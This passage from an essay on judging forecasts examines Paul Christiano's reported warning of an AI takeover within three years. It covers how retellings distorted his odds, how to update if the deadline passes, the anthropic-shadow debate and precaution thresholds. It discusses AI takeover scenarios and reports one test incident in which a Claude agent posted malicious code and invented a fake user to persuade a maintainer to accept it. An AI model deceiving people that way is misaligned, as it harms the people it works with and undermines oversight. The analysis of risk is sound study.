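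The last row is easy to forget, but most of the AI forecasts that Todd scored were too slow. A mixture that allows only for dates that are too early will always produce a discount. Giving any weight to "half as long" would be hard to justify for Musk but reasonable for a panel of academic researchers.

The weights should already reflect the source's record, so the reader shouldn't lower the final probability again for past lapses. New lapses change the weights. If four years pass without the event, they become about 0.30, 0.43 and 0.27, and the same statement from the same source would then justify a probability of 30%.

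### Christiano's three years

Predictions of catastrophe usually involve at least two dates, one for a dangerous capability and one for the disaster that might follow. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI on people's ratings of its answers, gave both dates in November 2026. He had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen.

He gave the warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, which ran from 9 to 11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*). *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes the opening night at length. A week later, Christiano gave shorter-term figures in an interview (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

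| Part of the record | What Christiano said |
|---|---|
| Disaster | An AI takeover, in which AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" and people are powerless to stop them |
| Deadline | Within three years, so by 9 November 2029 |
| Probability | "High", and "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible |
| Probability over the next year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% at full speed |
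| Capability | Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything |
| Probability of the capability within a year | "Maybe a 1/3 chance" if nobody slows down |

These figures are consistent. At a constant hazard rate, a 50% chance over three years implies a 21% chance in the first year, which is significantly more than 10%. Christiano also said that much of the risk lies beyond the next six to 12 months, so his first-year figure could reasonably be a little lower than 21%.

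Within days, retellings were already changing the terms. The subtitle of Wells's article has a top researcher saying that AI "will probably kill most of us". Christiano put a takeover at about even odds and thought it reasonably likely that many people would die in one, which together don't make the deaths of most people probable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, gives a 50% chance that "things end disastrously" if developers press ahead, but omits the three-year deadline. The headline of Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026) presents a comparison of two rough magnitudes as an estimate. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, quotes the three-year sentence accurately but leaves out the coin flip and its condition.

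Christiano's concern moved earlier, so his warning isn't part of a rolling postponement. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and be made safe. By that September he was warning of a possible loss of control "in the very near term". Constantin reports that his reasons included METR's findings and hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month.

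Keeping the two dates separate makes the warning easier to examine. If a takeover within a year requires superintelligence, a 10% chance of takeover and a one in three chance of superintelligence imply that superintelligence built that soon would take over within the year about 30% of the time. The implied figure is probably higher, because the one in three assumes that nobody slows down and the 10% doesn't. A critic may think superintelligence is decades away but agree with Christiano about what it would do, or expect it next year but think it will be easy to control.

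### If November 2029 passes quietly

Suppose developers race ahead for three years and no takeover happens. A sceptic who had given takeover a 1% chance would have given this outcome 99%, while Christiano gave it 50%, so the likelihood ratio is about 2 in the sceptic's favour. A reader who had been undecided between them should become about 66% confident in the sceptic's view, which falls well short of refuting Christiano's. A quiet first year would be much weaker evidence. Christiano gave it a 90% chance, so anyone who declares the warning a failure in November 2027 will be wrong.

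What happens during the three years also affects how to judge the forecast. If superintelligence arrives early and still hasn't taken over by the deadline, the claim that it leads to disaster looks weaker. If it doesn't arrive by then, the forecast was wrong about speed, and that claim remains untested. If governments or companies slow development substantially, the coin-flip estimate can't be scored, because it assumed they wouldn't. Christiano did say that the risk would stay "exceptionally high" even then, but he gave no number. A slowdown wouldn't by itself show that his warning had averted a takeover.

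### Why nobody sees extinction forecasts come true

Since no survivor can ever see a prediction of human extinction come true, it is tempting to conclude that the failures mean nothing.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes a related argument about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. Scientists estimate how often these happen by looking for traces of past ones. But a disaster that wiped everyone out would leave nobody to study its traces, so the worst disasters are missing from any record we can read.

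In an invented example, 1,000 dangerous planets each have a 50% chance of a giant eruption, and 1,000 safer planets each have a 10% chance. Life survives one eruption in ten on either kind of planet.

| What happened | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 900 |
| Eruption, and life survived | 50 | 10 |
| Eruption, and life ended | 450 | 90 |

Life survives on 550 of the dangerous planets, and only 50 of those, or 9%, have had an eruption. The true chance was 50%, or 5.5 times as high, the same ratio Ćirković and colleagues calculate for these numbers. If life never survived an eruption, none of the surviving planets would have had one. The researchers conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events certain to cause extinction.

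Thomas (2024) replies in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this leaves out half of the evidence. The inhabitants also know that they are alive, and survival is more likely on a safer planet. Suppose their planet has had no eruption, and they don't know which kind it is. Among the surviving planets, a clean record is almost as common on the dangerous ones (91%) as on the safer ones (99%), so the record favours "safer" by only 1.09 to 1. But life survived on 910 safer planets and 550 dangerous ones, which favours "safer" by 1.65 to 1. Multiplying the two gives 1.8 to 1, or 900 to 500. The two effects cancel, so the inhabitants would get the same answer by reading the record in the ordinary way and ignoring selection.

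The online post *Against Anthropic Shadow* tests the same point with Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. If surviving gave you no evidence about which gun you had picked, you would have no reason to prefer either one for a second round. But players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive about one time in 1,000, because switching guarantees one turn with the gun that almost always fires. The post's author is "extremely uncertain" about the wider argument, and finds that the shadow reappears if there are many inhabited planets and people reason as though they were picked at random from everyone at the same point in their planet's history, which is a rather specific assumption to base a risk estimate on.

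The critics seem to be right, and their argument applies to forecasters too. If someone gives a 50% chance of extinction by a certain date and the date passes, that counts against them as much as any other failed 50% forecast, even though nobody would have survived to see extinction happen. An unbroken string of such failures adds no evidence beyond the fact that people are still here.

The argument matters less for AI than either side's examples suggest. Ćirković and colleagues were concerned mainly with natural hazards that have had millions of years to strike. AI that could plausibly take over is new, if it exists at all. Optimists and pessimists alike expected humanity to survive the AI of 2010, so the fact that it did isn't evidence for either view. Some takeovers would also leave survivors who could confirm that Christiano had been right.

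Smaller events are more informative. Ćirković and colleagues suggest estimating the rate of large asteroid impacts from smaller craters and from other bodies in the solar system. The equivalent for AI is to count incidents that fall well short of disaster. In one example, which Field reports from Christiano's account, a Claude agent in a British safety test posted malicious code and then invented another user to persuade the human maintainer to accept it. Because people survive such incidents, they can check whether the incidents become more or less common as AI improves.

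### When 34% and 50% lead to different decisions

If a precaution costs *C* and would certainly prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than *C* ÷ *L*. With a cost of 20 and a loss of 100, the threshold is 20%. Both the source's 50% and the reader's 34% are above it, so the precaution is worth taking even though the reader doubts the source.

The owner also has to decide when to take it. Suppose waiting a year would cut the cost from 20 to 8, because the technology will be cheaper, but would leave the owner unprotected until then. The chance of the event in the first year is 16% according to the source's figures and 10% according to the mixture. The expected costs over four years are as follows.

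| Choice | Using the source's 50% | Using the reader's 34% |
|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 50 | 34 |
| Protect now | 20 | 20 |
| Wait a year, then protect if the event hasn't happened | 23 | 17 |

Protection is worth buying on either set of figures, but someone who believes the source should buy it now and someone who applies the discount should wait. If the protection is less effective, the discount can also change whether it is worth buying at all. If it only halves the chance of the loss, the threshold doubles to 40%, so it is worth buying at the source's 50% but not at the discounted 34%.

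People can disagree widely about a date and still agree that something needs to be done. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%, but both say that society needs a sensible plan. A precaution worth taking at a probability of 10% or more is justified on either estimate, while one that requires at least 30% is justified only on Kokotajlo's.

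Some precautions also take time to put in place. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can prevent theft, and Constantin reports Christiano's estimate that fixing their security would take at least months, possibly six to 12. Somebody who expects the danger in three years and somebody who expects it in six may both need to start that work soon. They could still reasonably disagree about the pause, which is a bigger sacrifice and which Christiano admits few others support. Mowshowitz adds that any plan should work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027.

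The rule breaks down when the loss is close to infinite. If extinction counts as a million times worse than taking a precaution, the threshold is one in a million, and the probability exceeds it even when the source is uninformative. The probability then no longer helps to choose between precautions, so the choice has to depend on whether each one would work and what dangers it brings.

### What to ask the source

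Much of this guesswork would be unnecessary if sources answered four questions when they announced a new date.

1. **What is the probability by a fixed date?** "By the end of 2029" can be compared with next year's answer, while "within three years" starts again each time somebody repeats it. The source should say whether the figure assumes that nobody slows down, and give a second figure if it does.
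2. **What exactly would count?** Christiano's definition of a takeover is better than most, because it includes a test, namely whether people who wanted to stop the AI could. A source that predicts a capability and a disaster should define and date each of them.
3. **What is the range?** Dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance show how far the median could later move without any new evidence.
4. **What would change the source's mind?** Christiano has said what made him more worried. It would be just as useful to know what result, by November 2027, would make him halve his estimate.
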